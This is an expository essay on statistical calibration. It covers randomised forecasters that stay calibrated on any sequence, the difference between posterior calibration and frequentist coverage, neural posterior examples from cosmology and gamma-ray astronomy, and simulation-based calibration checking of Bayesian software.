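A forecaster who always gives the coin a 50% chance of heads has to know that heads and tails are equally common overall to be sure of being calibrated. But Foster and Vohra prove in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster who randomises repeated forecasts can achieve long-run calibration on any sequence of outcomes, with no knowledge of what produces it.

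The forecaster has to randomise, because an adversary who knows a deterministic rule can make it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50 percent. Every forecast is then off by at least 50 percentage points. A forecaster who draws the forecast at random avoids this, even if the adversary knows the method and all past forecasts, provided the adversary has to fix the day's weather before seeing the draw. The forecaster sees past weather and chooses from a finite list of probabilities.

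*Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) gives a short proof that treats forecasting as a game over T days between a forecaster, who chooses from N evenly spaced probabilities, and a "rainmaker", who chooses the weather. The calibration error is the average gap between the stated probability and the actual frequency of rain, with each forecast weighted by how often it is used.

Suppose the forecaster knows the rainmaker's strategy, which may itself be random. Each day the forecaster can work out the true chance of rain and round it to the nearest allowed value. Rounding adds at most 1/(2N) to the error, and chance variation adds at most ½√(N/T) on average. If T is at least N³, the expected error is at most 1/N.

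So for every strategy of the rainmaker, the forecaster has a good reply. Von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem implies that, in a finite game with random strategies, the forecaster then has a single strategy that does equally well against all rainmakers. With ten allowed probabilities, 1,000 days are enough for an expected error of at most 10 percentage points. The proof does not construct the strategy, though other papers do. Hart recalls that several journals rejected the original result because it "cannot be true".

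A long calibrated record is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster understands the process. *Calibeating Made Simple (2026)* draws the same conclusion. The theorem guarantees that the calibration term of the Brier score becomes small, but it does not limit the refinement term. Foster and Hart show that a forecaster whose forecasts are already informative can easily remove the calibration term by replacing each forecast with the past frequency of rain on days when that forecast was made. No comparable adjustment can make a constant forecast informative.

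Stricter tests of a forecaster's record do not necessarily expose ignorance. Foster and Vohra describe a theorem by Alvaro Sandroni about tests that end after a fixed number of days and nearly always pass a forecaster who states the true probabilities. For any such test, an ignorant forecaster can nearly always pass too by using a randomised method. But that method may be impractical. Lance Fortnow and Vohra constructed a fast test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers, which is believed to be infeasible for ordinary computers.

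Sandroni's theorem also assumes that the tester does not know the process. Foster and Vohra consider a test that compares a forecaster's logarithmic score with the best achievable one, but object that the tester would have to know the best score in advance. When the generative model is known, the tester can compute it. The lowest possible expected Brier score after two flips of our coin is 5/24, so a forecaster who sees two flips from each of many coins and averages 0.25 is predicting worse than the flips allow, even if well calibrated.

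### Is calibration a useful standard at all?

The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld argued in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985) that long-run calibration is useless for choosing between coherent forecasters. He built on Dawid's theorem that a coherent forecaster must expect to be well calibrated. Suppose two forecasters are predicting flips of a coin whose chance of heads is θ. One has a uniform prior for θ, and the other has the prior density 2θ, which favours heads. Before seeing any flips, the first gives heads a probability of 1/2 and the second gives it 2/3. If they learn the outcomes as they go, each is sure of being calibrated in the long run, so requiring calibration gives neither a reason to change their mind.

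This is a good argument against using expected calibration to choose a prior, but a much weaker one against checking the actual record. If the coins come from the uniform generator, about 6,000 of 12,000 first flips will land heads, and the forecaster who said 2/3 will be visibly wrong. Experts can fail this check badly. Foster and Vohra quote Philip Tetlock's finding that optimistic pundits gave probabilities of 65 percent to rosy scenarios that came true 15 percent of the time, while pessimists gave 70 percent to bleak ones that came true 12 percent of the time. When the generative model is known, a discrepancy too large for chance shows that the reported probabilities did not come from the exact posterior.

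Seidenfeld's second objection was that, over a short record, a forecaster may get a better calibration score by being dishonest. Suppose two coins are each flipped once, one with a 90 percent chance of heads and the other with a 10 percent chance. Honest forecasts put each flip in its own group, and the expected squared calibration error is 0.09. Forecasting 50 percent for both puts them in one group and halves the expected error to 0.045, because the most likely result is one head and one tail. The Brier score removes this incentive, since its expected value is 0.09 for the honest forecasts and 0.25 for the 50 percent forecasts.

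Calibration is also useful in practice, whether or not the forecaster is an expert. Suppose somebody cancels a picnic whenever the forecast chance of rain is at least 50 percent. If it rains on only 10 percent of the days with a 50 percent forecast, this person would do better to go ahead on those days. Foster and Hart prove that the calibration term, computed with the decision-maker's own losses, equals the average amount lost by taking the stated probabilities at face value.

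## How does posterior calibration differ from frequentist coverage?

Posterior calibration is an average over runs that each draw a new θ, whereas frequentist coverage keeps θ fixed and redraws only the data. An interval can therefore contain θ 90 percent of the time by one measure and 25 percent of the time by the other, and both figures can be correct.

### Two intervals for one measurement

In the normal example, θ comes from N(0, 1), and y is θ plus an independent error e, also from N(0, 1). The exact 90 percent credible interval is y/2 ± 1.163, so it contains θ if y/2 lies within 1.163 of θ. Since y/2 − θ = (e − θ)/2, this happens when e lies within 2.326 of θ. At a fixed θ, the interval's coverage is therefore

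c(θ) = Φ(θ + 2.326) − Φ(θ − 2.326).

Coverage is 98 percent at θ = 0 but only 25 percent at θ = 3. The posterior mean is halfway between the measurement and 0, which raises coverage when θ is near 0 and lowers it when θ is far away. When θ = 3, the interval is centred at 1.5 on average and reaches 3 only if y is at least 3.67, which requires a measurement error of at least +0.67.

When θ is drawn from the prior, e − θ is normal with mean 0 and variance 2, so it lies within 2.326 (1.645√2) of zero in 90 percent of runs. Coverage is above 90 percent when θ is between −1.04 and 1.04, which happens in 70 percent of runs. Very low coverage has little effect on the average because θ is more than 2 away from 0 in fewer than 5 percent of runs.

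The standard confidence interval, y ± 1.645, contains θ whenever e is between −1.645 and 1.645. The distribution of e does not depend on θ, so coverage is 90 percent at every θ. Given y, however, θ follows N(y/2, 1/2), and for large y most of that distribution lies well below y. The posterior probability that the confidence interval contains θ is

Φ(y/√2 + 2.326) − Φ(y/√2 − 2.326) = c(y/√2).

This is the same function c, with y/√2 in place of θ. Over all runs, y/√2 is standard normal, just like θ, so the average is again 90 percent.

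| Fixed value | Credible interval, θ fixed | Confidence interval, θ fixed | Credible interval, y fixed | Confidence interval, y fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 90% | 90% | 98% |
| 1 | 91% | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| 2 | 63% | 90% | 90% | 82% |
| 3 | 25% | 90% | 90% | 58% |
| 4 | 5% | 90% | 90% | 31% |
| Average over all runs | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The 90 percent credible interval contains θ 90 percent of the time at every value of y, while the 90 percent confidence interval does so at every value of θ. Averaged over all runs, both contain θ 90 percent of the time. When y is 3, the credible interval runs from 0.34 to 2.66 and the confidence interval from 1.36 to 4.64. Among runs with y near 3, the credible interval contains θ 90 percent of the time and the confidence interval only 58 percent. Among runs with θ near 3, the credible interval contains θ 25 percent of the time and the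 confidence interval 90 percent. These two groups of runs differ, since θ is below 3 in 98 percent of the runs with y near 3.

We saw earlier that the exact posterior stays calibrated if we select runs by their data, but not if we select them by θ. The confidence interval keeps its coverage if we select runs by θ, but not if we select them by their data.

### Coverage at every θ implies calibration under every prior

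Let C(y) be any rule for making intervals that has 90 percent coverage at every fixed θ. If θ comes from a prior with density π(θ), the share of runs in which the interval contains θ is

∫ P(θ ∈ C(y) | θ) π(θ) dθ = ∫ 0.9 π(θ) dθ = 0.9.

If intervals have exactly 90 percent coverage at every value of θ, their average coverage is also 90 percent under any prior. If coverage is at least 90 percent at every θ, the average is at least 90 percent too.

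The reverse implication fails, and the credible interval in the table is a counterexample. It contains θ 90 percent of the time when θ comes from N(0, 1). If θ came from N(0, 4), e − θ would have variance 5 and the same interval would contain θ only 70 percent of the time. If θ were always 3, the interval would contain it 25 percent of the time.

If an interval contains the true parameter value 90 percent of the time under every prior, including priors that put all their probability on a single value, then it has 90 percent coverage at every θ. Fixed-parameter coverage is therefore equivalent to average calibration under all priors at once, whereas the exact posterior is guaranteed to be calibrated only under the prior in the generative model.

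Neither calibration nor coverage at every θ guarantees that an interval is informative. For example, a program could ignore the data and report the whole real line with probability 90 percent and the empty set otherwise. Its coverage would be exactly 90 percent at every θ.

### When do the two agree?

With enough data, the prior usually stops mattering. Suppose we have n measurements of θ with mean ȳ. The posterior is N(nȳ/(n + 1), 1/(n + 1)), and the same calculation as before gives the credible interval's coverage at θ:

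Φ(θ/√n + k) − Φ(θ/√n − k), with k = 1.645 √(1 + 1/n).

As n grows, θ/√n approaches 0 and k approaches 1.645, so coverage approaches 90 percent. At θ = 2, coverage rises from 63 percent with one observation to 85 percent with 10 and 89.5 percent with 100. For the same sample sizes, it rises from 25 to 78 to 89 percent at θ = 3 and falls from 98 to 92 to 90 percent at θ = 0.

This is a simple case of the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. The theorem applies to many independent observations from a smooth model with a fixed, finite number of parameters, and a prior whose density is positive and continuous around the true value. Under these conditions, the posterior approaches a normal distribution centred on the maximum likelihood estimate, the parameter value that makes the data most probable. The posterior's spread approaches the spread of that estimate around the truth over repeated data sets.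 Freedman (1999), in *On the Bernstein–von Mises Theorem with Infinite-Dimensional Parameters*, writes that Bayesians and frequentists are then "free to use each other's confidence sets".

The theorem does not specify how many observations are enough, and in the normal example that number depends on θ. With 100 observations, coverage at θ = 10 is still only 74 percent. For any n, coverage is close to zero when θ is far enough from 0.

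Some priors, called matching priors, give credible intervals whose frequentist coverage equals their posterior probability at any sample size. The flat prior is a matching prior for a location parameter, where y equals θ plus an error whose distribution does not depend on θ. In the normal example, a flat prior gives the posterior N(y, 1), so the 90 percent credible interval is y ± 1.645, the same as the confidence interval. The intervals match because y − θ has the same distribution whether θ is fixed and y varies, as in the frequentist calculation, or y is fixed and θ varies, as in the flat-prior posterior.

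A flat prior over the whole real line is not a probability distribution, because it integrates to infinity. You can't draw θ from it, so no generative model has this posterior as its exact posterior. But a very wide prior comes close. For example, with N(0, 100), coverage at θ = 2 is 90.2 percent.

A prior that matches for one unknown may not match for another. *Calibrated Bayes* (Little, 2006) gives an example that also shows how easily credible and confidence intervals can stop agreeing. Seven observations from a normal distribution with unknown mean μ and standard deviation σ have sample mean 1 and sample standard deviation 1. The usual 95 percent confidence interval for μ is 1 ± 0.92. With a prior proportional to 1/σ, this is also the 95 percent credible interval.

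The experimenter then remembers extra sources of variability, which imply that σ is greater than 1.5. Adding this constraint to the prior widens the Bayesian interval to 1 ± 1.45. The original interval still has exactly 95 percent coverage, but it is narrower than the 1 ± 1.11 that everybody would report if σ were known to be 1.5. A referee objected that an interval that ignores the bound is not a fair example of frequentist practice. Little replies that he knows of no interval with exact coverage that properly accounts for the bound.

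### Infinitely many unknowns

The Bernstein–von Mises theorem assumes a fixed number of parameters, but many problems have infinitely many. *An Analysis of Bayesian Inference for Nonparametric Regression* (Cox, 1993) studies one such problem, estimating an unknown curve from noisy measurements at n points, with a normal prior over smooth curves. The frequentist coverage of the posterior regions tends to exceed the stated level. But for almost every curve drawn from the prior, coverage falls below any given positive number infinitely often as n grows.

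Freedman found a simpler version that explains why. It has an infinite list of unknowns β₁, β₂, and so on, each measured once with error variance 1/n. If the prior for βᵢ is N(0, 1/i²), the data dominate the prior when i is much smaller than √n, and the prior dominates when i is much larger. Around i = √n the two have equal weight, as in our example with a single measurement. More data move this boundary further down the list, but there are always unknowns near it.

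Suppose we report a ball around the posterior mean that holds 90 percent of the posterior probability. Let T be the squared distance from the posterior mean to the truth. For large n, the posterior distribution of T is approximately normal with mean C and variance D, whatever the data. If we fix the unknowns and redraw the data, T is again approximately normal, but with mean C + U√F and variance G, where F + G = D and U depends on the unknowns and on n. The term U√F is therefore a fixed bias for the frequentist, but the Bayesian counts it as part of the random variation in T.

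With this prior, Freedman's integrals give F = D/8. The ball's coverage is then about 91 percent if U = 0, 73 percent if U = 2 and 98 percent if U = −2. For lists drawn from the prior, U is approximately standard normal at any given n, and coverage averages 90 percent, as the general guarantee implies.

Freedman proves that for almost every list drawn from the prior, U eventually passes any bound in both directions as n grows. Coverage therefore gets arbitrarily close to 0 at some sample sizes and to 100 percent at others. The worst cases are extremely rare, because coverage below 1 percent would require U to be almost 10, which a standard normal variable practically never reaches. Moderate shortfalls are much more common.

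Freedman concludes that anyone who wants frequentist coverage in such a problem has to compute it. The warning also applies to models with a large but finite number of parameters, because the data overwhelm the prior only if the sample is large relative to that number. Agreement is easier to get for a single quantity. Bickel and Kleijn (2012) prove in *The Semiparametric Bernstein–von Mises Theorem* that, in smooth models with a suitable prior, the posterior for a parameter of interest can have the usual normal limit even though the model also contains an infinite-dimensional unknown.

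### Which property should we want?

Berger distinguishes four types of frequentism, three of which are relevant here. Procedural frequentism requires coverage at fixed θ. Empirical frequentism requires that, over a long series of real problems, the average accuracy achieved be no lower than the average accuracy reported, and ideally equal to it. Conditional frequentism assesses accuracy separately for different kinds of data sets. Berger considers it an improvement on empirical frequentism but much more complex, and treats the empirical version as the gold standard for most purposes.

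For intervals, the empirical principle says that

(average reported confidence) − (share of intervals that contained their θ)

should go to zero as the number of problems grows. The reported confidence may depend on the data. Intervals with 90 percent coverage at every θ satisfy the principle whatever problems come up. Exact credible intervals satisfy it if the values of θ follow the prior.

The empirical principle therefore gives no reason to prefer the confidence interval when the generative model is known, and in the normal example the credible interval is 29 percent shorter. If the prior is a guess, coverage at every θ protects against the guess being wrong.

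This reading of frequentism goes back to Jerzy Neyman, who introduced confidence intervals in the 1930s. According to Berger, Neyman repeatedly said that the point was to use a procedure on different real problems, not on the imaginary repetitions of one problem that textbooks describe. In a discussion of Berger's article, Rousseau (2023) also finds support for the empirical criterion in a 1977 paper by Neyman. If this is right, a guarantee at every fixed θ matters mainly because it ensures a good average without any assumption about which values of θ will turn up.

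Another compromise is called calibrated Bayes. Its best-known statement is Donald Rubin's 1984 advice that applied statisticians should be "Bayesian in principle and calibrated to the real world in practice". Roderick Little argues that Bayesian methods are strong at drawing conclusions from an assumed model but weak at choosing and checking the model, and that frequentist methods are the reverse. He therefore recommends using Bayes' rule for inference and frequency calculations to test whether the model is adequate.

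In the example with seven observations, Little checks the fitted model by simulating new data sets from it, including the constraint that σ is above 1.5. About 6.5 percent of them have a sample variance as low as the observed one. That is low but not exceptional, so the check does not rule out the model. Little admits that the boundary between inference and model selection is still sketchy in this approach.

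A calibrated Bayesian uses frequency calculations to detect a wrong model. One who knew the generative model would only need to check the computation, and wouldn't worry that coverage at θ = 3 is 25 percent.

A different argument comes from decision theory. *Are calibration and rational decisions mutually exclusive?*, a two-part post on the forum LessWrong, concludes that a rational agent cannot be perfectly calibrated in full generality. It relies on Abraham Wald's complete class theorem. Wald measured a decision rule by its risk, which is the expected loss at each fixed θ, averaged over possible data. One rule dominates another if its risk is never higher and is lower for at least one θ. The theorem states that, under weak conditions, the undominated rules are exactly those that minimize expected loss under some posterior.

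In the normal example with squared error loss, estimating θ by y has a risk of 1 at every θ. The posterior mean, y/2, has a risk of (1 + θ²)/4. Its risk is lower than that of y when θ is between −1.73 and 1.73, which happens in 92 percent of runs, and higher when θ is outside that range, so neither estimator dominates the other.

The post's conclusion depends on defining calibration as coverage at every fixed θ, which posterior intervals generally lack. If calibration is instead averaged over the prior, there is no conflict, because an agent who knows the generative model and uses the exact posterior is calibrated and minimizes expected loss. Even under the stricter definition, a conflict is not inevitable, because the flat prior in the normal example gives the estimate y, which no rule dominates, and intervals with exact coverage.

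The strongest case for fixed-parameter coverage comes from scientists who study a single unknown. Alokda, Porciani and Eggemeier (2026), in *Coverage is not enough*, argue that real observations come from one true set of parameter values, so we should test a method by redrawing data at those fixed values. This is persuasive for a constant of nature, since there is no population of universes for a prior to describe, but less so for the temperature of a star, because stars form a population that a good prior can describe. And because nobody knows the true value in advance, a scientist would need good coverage at every plausible value, not just one.

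### A network that passed the averaged tests

Alokda and colleagues tested the argument on f_NL, which measures how far density fluctuations in the early universe departed from a normal distribution, with 0 meaning no departure. They trained neural networks on 800 simulated universes with f_NL between −300 and 300. Each network learned to distinguish matching pairs of f_NL and data from mismatched ones, and its output can be converted into a posterior. For comparison, they computed conventional posteriors by assuming that the data summaries were normally distributed.

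The networks passed standard calibration tests that average over the prior (a later section explains these tests). The researchers then applied both methods to 1,000 new simulations, all with f_NL = 0, using five sets of data summaries.

| Interval | Networks: share containing 0 | Conventional method: share containing 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 68 percent | 58–62% | 70–73% |
| 95 percent | 91–96% | 97–99% |

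With 1,000 simulations, chance variation in the first row is only about 1.5 percentage points, too little to explain the networks' shortfall. But as the authors point out, even an exact posterior may not have its stated coverage at a fixed parameter value. We therefore need to know how much of the shortfall an exact posterior would also have.

Posterior calibration and frequentist coverage probably differ very little for f_NL. Its prior is flat over its range, and the average summaries depend almost linearly on it, so this is close to the location problem in which a flat prior gives exact agreement. The true value is also in the middle of the range. If the edges of the prior have any effect there, they should raise coverage, as they do at θ = 0 in the normal example, where coverage is above 90 percent. The conventional intervals do contain 0 slightly too often, but the networks' intervals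 contain it too rarely, which suggests approximation error.

Alokda and colleagues also list an approximately normal posterior as sufficient for agreement, but the prior has to be weak as well. In our example, the posterior is exactly normal for every y, yet coverage at θ = 3 is 25 percent.

The averaged tests may have missed the problem because errors in the middle of the range cancelled errors elsewhere, or because the tests were too weak. They used only 200 simulations, so the coverage of a 68 percent interval would vary by about 3.3 percentage points by chance alone. The researchers had also tried 300 training configurations and chosen the one that did best on a calibration test, apparently on the same 200 simulations.

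The most striking result came from combining the power spectrum, which describes how strongly matter clusters at each scale, with the bispectrum, which captures patterns among three points. More data should usually give a narrower posterior. With the conventional method, the combined posterior was at least as narrow as both separate posteriors in 84.3 percent of the simulations. With the network, this happened in only 6.7 percent, or 19.8 percent when the network was chosen by its training loss instead of the calibration test.

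The paper describes these combined posteriors as underconfident, and they are too wide compared with the conventional ones, but their 68 percent intervals contained the truth only 62 percent of the time. Excess width alone would have raised that figure, so the centres of the intervals must also be less accurate than they should be. The network seems to have lost information in the data. Unsurprisingly, the averaged tests did not detect this, because a posterior can ignore data and still be calibrated on average, as the program that reports the prior does.

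This failure also comes mostly from approximation error, because the conventional method was tested on the same fixed truth and combined the data successfully. However, the conventional method is only approximate, and the power spectrum was the only summary that passed all six tests of normality. For the power spectrum alone, where the comparison is most reliable, the network's 68 percent intervals covered the truth 58 percent of the time, and the conventional method's covered it 71 percent of the time.

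### Adjusting a posterior to cover at every θ

A better-trained network will help if the problem is approximation error, but even a perfect network will fail if the problem is that θ lies far out in the prior. Carzon, Masserano and colleagues (2025) propose a method for both situations, Frequentist-Bayes (FreB), in *Trustworthy scientific inference for inverse problems with generative models*.

The method starts with a posterior density q(θ | y), usually from a neural network. It then uses new pairs of θ and y, with θ spread over the whole range of interest and y drawn from the correct data model. It evaluates q at each pair and uses these values to learn a cut-off t(θ) for every θ, which q exceeds in 90 percent of the data sets generated at that θ. Given the actual observation y, the confidence set contains every θ for which q(θ | y) > t(θ).

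The set contains the true θ exactly when q at that θ exceeds the cut-off t, which is chosen so that this happens 90 percent of the time. This coverage holds even if q is a poor approximation or uses the wrong prior. An ordinary credible region instead uses one cut-off for all values of θ, set so that the region holds 90 percent of the posterior.

The quality of q still affects the size of the sets. Carzon and colleagues prove that if q is the exact posterior, no other sets with the same coverage at every θ are smaller on average over the generative model. For each θ, we choose which data sets will have confidence sets that include it. Together, these data sets must have 90 percent probability when θ is true, but as little probability as possible under p(y). By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about hypothesis tests, the best choice is the data sets with the highest ratio p(y |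 θ)/p(y). By Bayes' rule, this ratio equals the posterior density at θ divided by the prior density. The prior density at θ is the same for all data sets, so ranking them by posterior density gives the same collection.

By our calculation, the FreB interval for the normal example runs from −1.28 to 1.28 when y = 0 and from 0.90 to 5.28 when y = 4. The standard confidence interval is 3.29 wide for every y, so the FreB interval is narrower near the centre of the prior and wider far from it.

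| 90 percent interval | Average width | Coverage at θ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Credible | 2.33 | 5% |
| FreB | 2.81 | 90% |
| Standard confidence | 3.29 | 90% |

Using the prior removes about half of the difference in width between the confidence interval and the credible interval, but the interval's posterior probability is no longer 90 percent for every y. It is 93 percent when y = 0 and 88 percent when y = 2.

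Carzon and colleagues demonstrate the method on this normal model with a true value of 4, and then on a problem where the unknown is a point in the plane and each coordinate has prior N(0, 2). In the second problem, the measurement error has a standard deviation of 1 in each direction half the time and 0.1 the other half. They trained a network on 50,000 simulated pairs and learned the cut-offs from another 30,000, with true points spread evenly over a square from −10 to 10 in each coordinate.

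The 95 percent credible regions had poor coverage for true points far from the origin, such as (8.5, −8.5). Training surely included no examples near that point, so some of the error may come from extrapolation. But the exact posterior would do no better. For a measurement that far out, it attributes the measurement to the larger kind of error and moves the estimate a third of the way back to the origin. Its 95 percent region would contain the true point in fewer than one run in a thousand. After the adjustment, coverage was close to 95 percent across the square, and the sets were smaller for a true point at the origin than for the distant ones.

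In this example, unlike the one with f_NL, the gap between average calibration and fixed-parameter coverage comes almost entirely from the difference in conditioning.

Both causes appear in a study of gamma rays. When a gamma ray hits the atmosphere, it produces a shower of particles, from which astronomers infer the ray's energy and direction. Carzon and colleagues trained a network on simulated rays with the energy distribution of the Crab Nebula. The network's 90 percent regions contained the true values for 86 percent of rays from the Crab, 81 percent from the galaxy Markarian 421, and 73 percent from a hypothetical dark matter source that emits more rays of very high energy.

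Approximation error probably causes most of the shortfall for the Crab, since the energies match those in training, although the arrival angles are distributed somewhat differently. The further drop to 73 percent comes from using the Crab's energies as the prior for a different source. The adjusted sets had about 90 percent coverage for all three.

The guarantee holds only if the extra simulations come from the correct data model and cover every θ of interest, and coverage is exact only in the limit of many simulations.

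Whether the adjustment is worth making depends on how much we trust the prior. If the prior in the two-dimensional example really generated the true points, one as far out as (8.5, −8.5) would occur less than once in a thousand trillion draws, and the credible regions would contain the true point 95 percent of the time. But an astronomer observing an unfamiliar source can't be sure that its true parameters were drawn from the prior.

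## How is an approximate posterior tested when only a simulator is available?

The usual test is to simulate many pairs of θ and y, compute the approximate posterior from each y, and check where the true θ falls among draws from that posterior. The test doesn't require the exact posterior, which usually can't be computed for realistic models.

### Why simulating is easier than inference

Bayes' rule divides by p(y), an integral over all values of θ that is usually intractable. Sometimes p(y | θ) is intractable too. Bretherton, Bon and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Transformations for Bayesian Score Calibration*, simulate an epidemic among 763 people. At each of 20 time steps, random numbers of people catch the disease, recover or lose their immunity, and only some of the infected people appear in the data. The simulation takes a few lines of code, but p(y | θ), the probability of a particular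 series of counts, is a sum over every hidden history of infections and recoveries that could have produced it.

Analysts therefore use approximations. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) produces a long sequence of draws whose distribution approaches the posterior, and it needs p(θ) p(y | θ) but not p(y). Variational inference searches a simple family of distributions for the closest match to the posterior. Simulation-based inference usually trains a neural network on simulated pairs and doesn't need to evaluate p(y | θ). *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (Dax, Heimel and Louppe, 2026) reviews this approach. Any of these methods can fail because of a bug or because it doesn't suit a particular model.

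The simulator gives us one exact draw from each posterior because, as shown earlier, the θ in a simulated pair (θ, y) follows p(θ | y). This holds even if we don't know what that posterior looks like. We can learn very little about a posterior from one draw, but we can use a thousand pairs to test a program that computes posteriors.

### The rank test

Cook, Gelman and Rubin (2006) used this fact to test Bayesian software. For each simulated data set, they computed the fraction of posterior draws below the true θ. With an exact posterior and very many draws, this fraction is uniform between 0 and 1. They converted the fractions to z-scores with the inverse of Φ and applied a chi-squared test.

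Talts and colleagues found a flaw in the 2006 procedure. With L draws, the fraction can take only L + 1 values, including 0 and 1, whose z-scores are infinite. With 99 draws from an exact posterior, 2 percent of simulations produce one of these two values. The test also assumes independent draws, but successive MCMC draws tend to resemble each other. When Talts and colleagues applied the procedure to a linear regression that Stan computes very accurately, the histogram wrongly suggested serious problems.

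Their replacement, now known as simulation-based calibration checking (SBC), works with whole-number ranks:

1. Draw θ from the prior.
2. Draw y from the data model, given that θ.
3. Run the program on y and take L roughly independent draws from its posterior.
4. Count the draws that are below the true θ. This is the rank, a number from 0 to L.
5. Repeat N times and compare the histogram of ranks with a uniform one.

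If the program computes the exact posterior, each rank has probability 1/(L + 1), as proved earlier. MCMC users normally keep only about every tenth draw, to make the draws nearly independent. Otherwise the draws bunch together, so the true θ is too often above or below all of them, and the histogram has spikes at both ends.

Talts and colleagues recommend about 20 simulations per bar and draw a band that should contain 99 percent of the bars, so one bar slightly outside it is weak evidence of a problem. For example, with 99 draws per simulation, 1,000 simulations and two ranks per bar, the histogram has 50 bars with an expected height of 20, and the band runs from about 10 to 32.

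A failed test shows that the simulator, the model code and the algorithm do not all agree, but it doesn't show which of them is wrong.

### Reading the histogram

The shape of the histogram often hints at the error. For the normal example, where the exact posterior is N(y/2, 1/2), the table shows what happens if a program gets the standard deviation or the centre wrong.

| Reported posterior | 90% intervals containing θ | Ranks in the lowest tenth | Ranks in the middle fifth | Ranks in the highest tenth | Shape |
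|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 90% | 10% | 20% | 10% | Flat |
| Half the standard deviation | 59% | 26% | 10% | 26% | U |
| Twice the standard deviation | 99.9% | 0.5% | 39% | 0.5% | Hump |
| Centre too high by half a standard deviation | 86% | 22% | 18% | 4% | Downward slope |

If the posterior is too narrow, the true θ often lies above or below most of the draws, so extreme ranks are too common. If it is too wide, the draws surround the true θ and middle ranks are too common. If its centre is too high, most draws are above the true θ and low ranks are too common.

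These shapes can have other causes. For example, a U-shaped histogram can result from correlated draws, or from a posterior whose centre is too high for some data sets and too low for others.

SBC is easy to confuse with an older check that compares the prior with the average of the posteriors over all simulated data sets. These two distributions are equal when the posteriors are exact. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* lists several papers that treat the two checks as one, and shows that a wrong posterior can pass either check and fail the other. Suppose a sign error makes a program report N(−y/2, 1/2) instead of N(y/2, 1/2). The average of its posteriors is N(0, 1), the same as the prior, so it passes the older check. But its 90 percent intervals contain θ only 54 percent of the time, and the SBC rank histogram would quickly show a strong U shape.

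### How many simulations are enough?

The number of intervals that contain θ in N independent simulations follows a binomial distribution. If the true coverage is c, the observed coverage has standard deviation √(c(1 − c)/N). For c = 0.9, this is 3 percentage points with 100 simulations, about 1 point with 1,000, and 0.3 points with 10,000.

A few dozen simulations are plenty to detect the posterior with half the correct standard deviation. The posterior with the shifted centre is harder to detect from its coverage. With 100 simulations, 86 percent is only 1.4 standard deviations below 90 percent, but with 1,000 it is more than four standard deviations below. Ranks reveal this error with far fewer simulations. In 100 simulations, about 22 ranks should fall in the lowest tenth, compared with an expected 10 for an exact posterior, with a standard deviation of 3.

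MCMC must be run in full for every simulation, so thousands of simulations may take too much computation. A trained neural network can produce a new posterior almost immediately.

### Errors that cancel

A program that ignores its data and reports the prior as the posterior has uniform ranks for θ, so SBC cannot detect it from those ranks. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* shows that this limitation, which many researchers long thought applied to SBC in general, comes from ranking only the unknowns. We can instead rank any number computed from both θ and y, which the paper calls a test quantity. We compute it once with the true θ and once with each posterior draw, keeping y the same.

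The likelihood p(y | θ) is a particularly useful test quantity. In the normal example, it is highest at θ = y and falls with distance, so ranking by likelihood means ranking by closeness to the measurement. An exact posterior draw is closer to y than the true θ is in half of all comparisons. If the program returns the prior instead, its draws don't depend on y, and the true θ is closer in about 70 percent of comparisons, which makes its ranks visibly too high.

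Another repair is to reverse the ranking for some data sets. A program that reports the prior produces too many high ranks when y is positive and an equal excess of low ranks when y is negative. If the test quantity is θ in the first case and −θ in the second, both excesses become high ranks, and 19 percent of all ranks fall in the highest tenth. We could also test the two groups of runs separately, but each test would then have only half the simulations.

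The paper proves three results that explain when SBC works:

- An exact posterior gives uniform ranks for every test quantity, including those that depend on the data.
- If a program's posterior for a test quantity is wrong but the ranks are uniform, there is some group of data sets in which the ranks are not uniform. The errors in different groups cancel.
- For any wrong posterior, there is a test quantity that exposes the error. It is the ratio of the exact posterior density to the reported one.

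The ratio works because the posterior's errors at different values of y cannot cancel. For a given y, values of θ with a ratio of 2 are twice as common among true values as among the program's draws, and values with a ratio of 1/2 are half as common. The true θ therefore tends to have a higher ratio than the draws at every y where the posterior is wrong.

Anyone who could calculate this ratio would already have the exact posterior and wouldn't need the test. But for a program that reports the prior, the ratio is p(θ | y)/p(θ), which equals p(y | θ)/p(y) by Bayes' rule. Since p(y) is the same for all draws in a run, ranking them by this ratio is the same as ranking them by likelihood. For other faults, the likelihood is only a rough substitute for the ratio.

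The paper tests these ideas on a model with two unknowns whose correlation is 0.8, using several deliberately faulty programs.

| Fault | Ranks of the two unknowns | Likelihood of all the data | Other test quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores all 3 measurements | Pass | Fails after a handful of simulations | Likelihoods of single measurements also fail |
| Ignores 1 of 3 measurements | Pass | Fails after about 20 simulations | Likelihood of the ignored measurement fails more clearly |
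| Ignores 1 of 20 measurements | Pass | Only a small discrepancy after 1,000 simulations | Likelihood of the ignored measurement fails fairly quickly |
| Reports the unknowns as uncorrelated | Pass | First to show serious problems | Sum, difference and product of the unknowns also fail fairly quickly |

The first three rows differ so much because their posteriors are at different distances from the exact one. Ignoring all three measurements doubles the standard deviation of each unknown. Ignoring one of three increases it by 15 percent, and ignoring one of 20 by only 2.5 percent. The overall likelihood may therefore never reveal an off-by-one error in code that reads a large data set.

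The likelihood is also poor at finding mistakes in the prior. Users of Stan had proposed three ways to program four increasing probabilities that sum to 1, and one derivation had an exponent that was off by one. SBC detected the error soonest when it tested the smallest of the four probabilities or the prior density, and much later when it tested the likelihood. The resulting posteriors were only slightly biased, so an informal look at the output would probably have missed the error.

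No fixed list of test quantities can rule out every error. The paper constructs a faulty posterior whose ranks are too low when the average measurement is positive and too high otherwise. Tests on the individual unknowns miss this error, but tests on their absolute values detect it immediately. Its authors could not think of a plausible bug that would behave this way, which is somewhat reassuring. Adding more test quantities also raises the chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent tests at the 5 percent level, an exact posterior has a 64 percent chance of failing at least one. The paper recommends testing each unknown and the overall likelihood by default, plus a few quantities that matter for the application.

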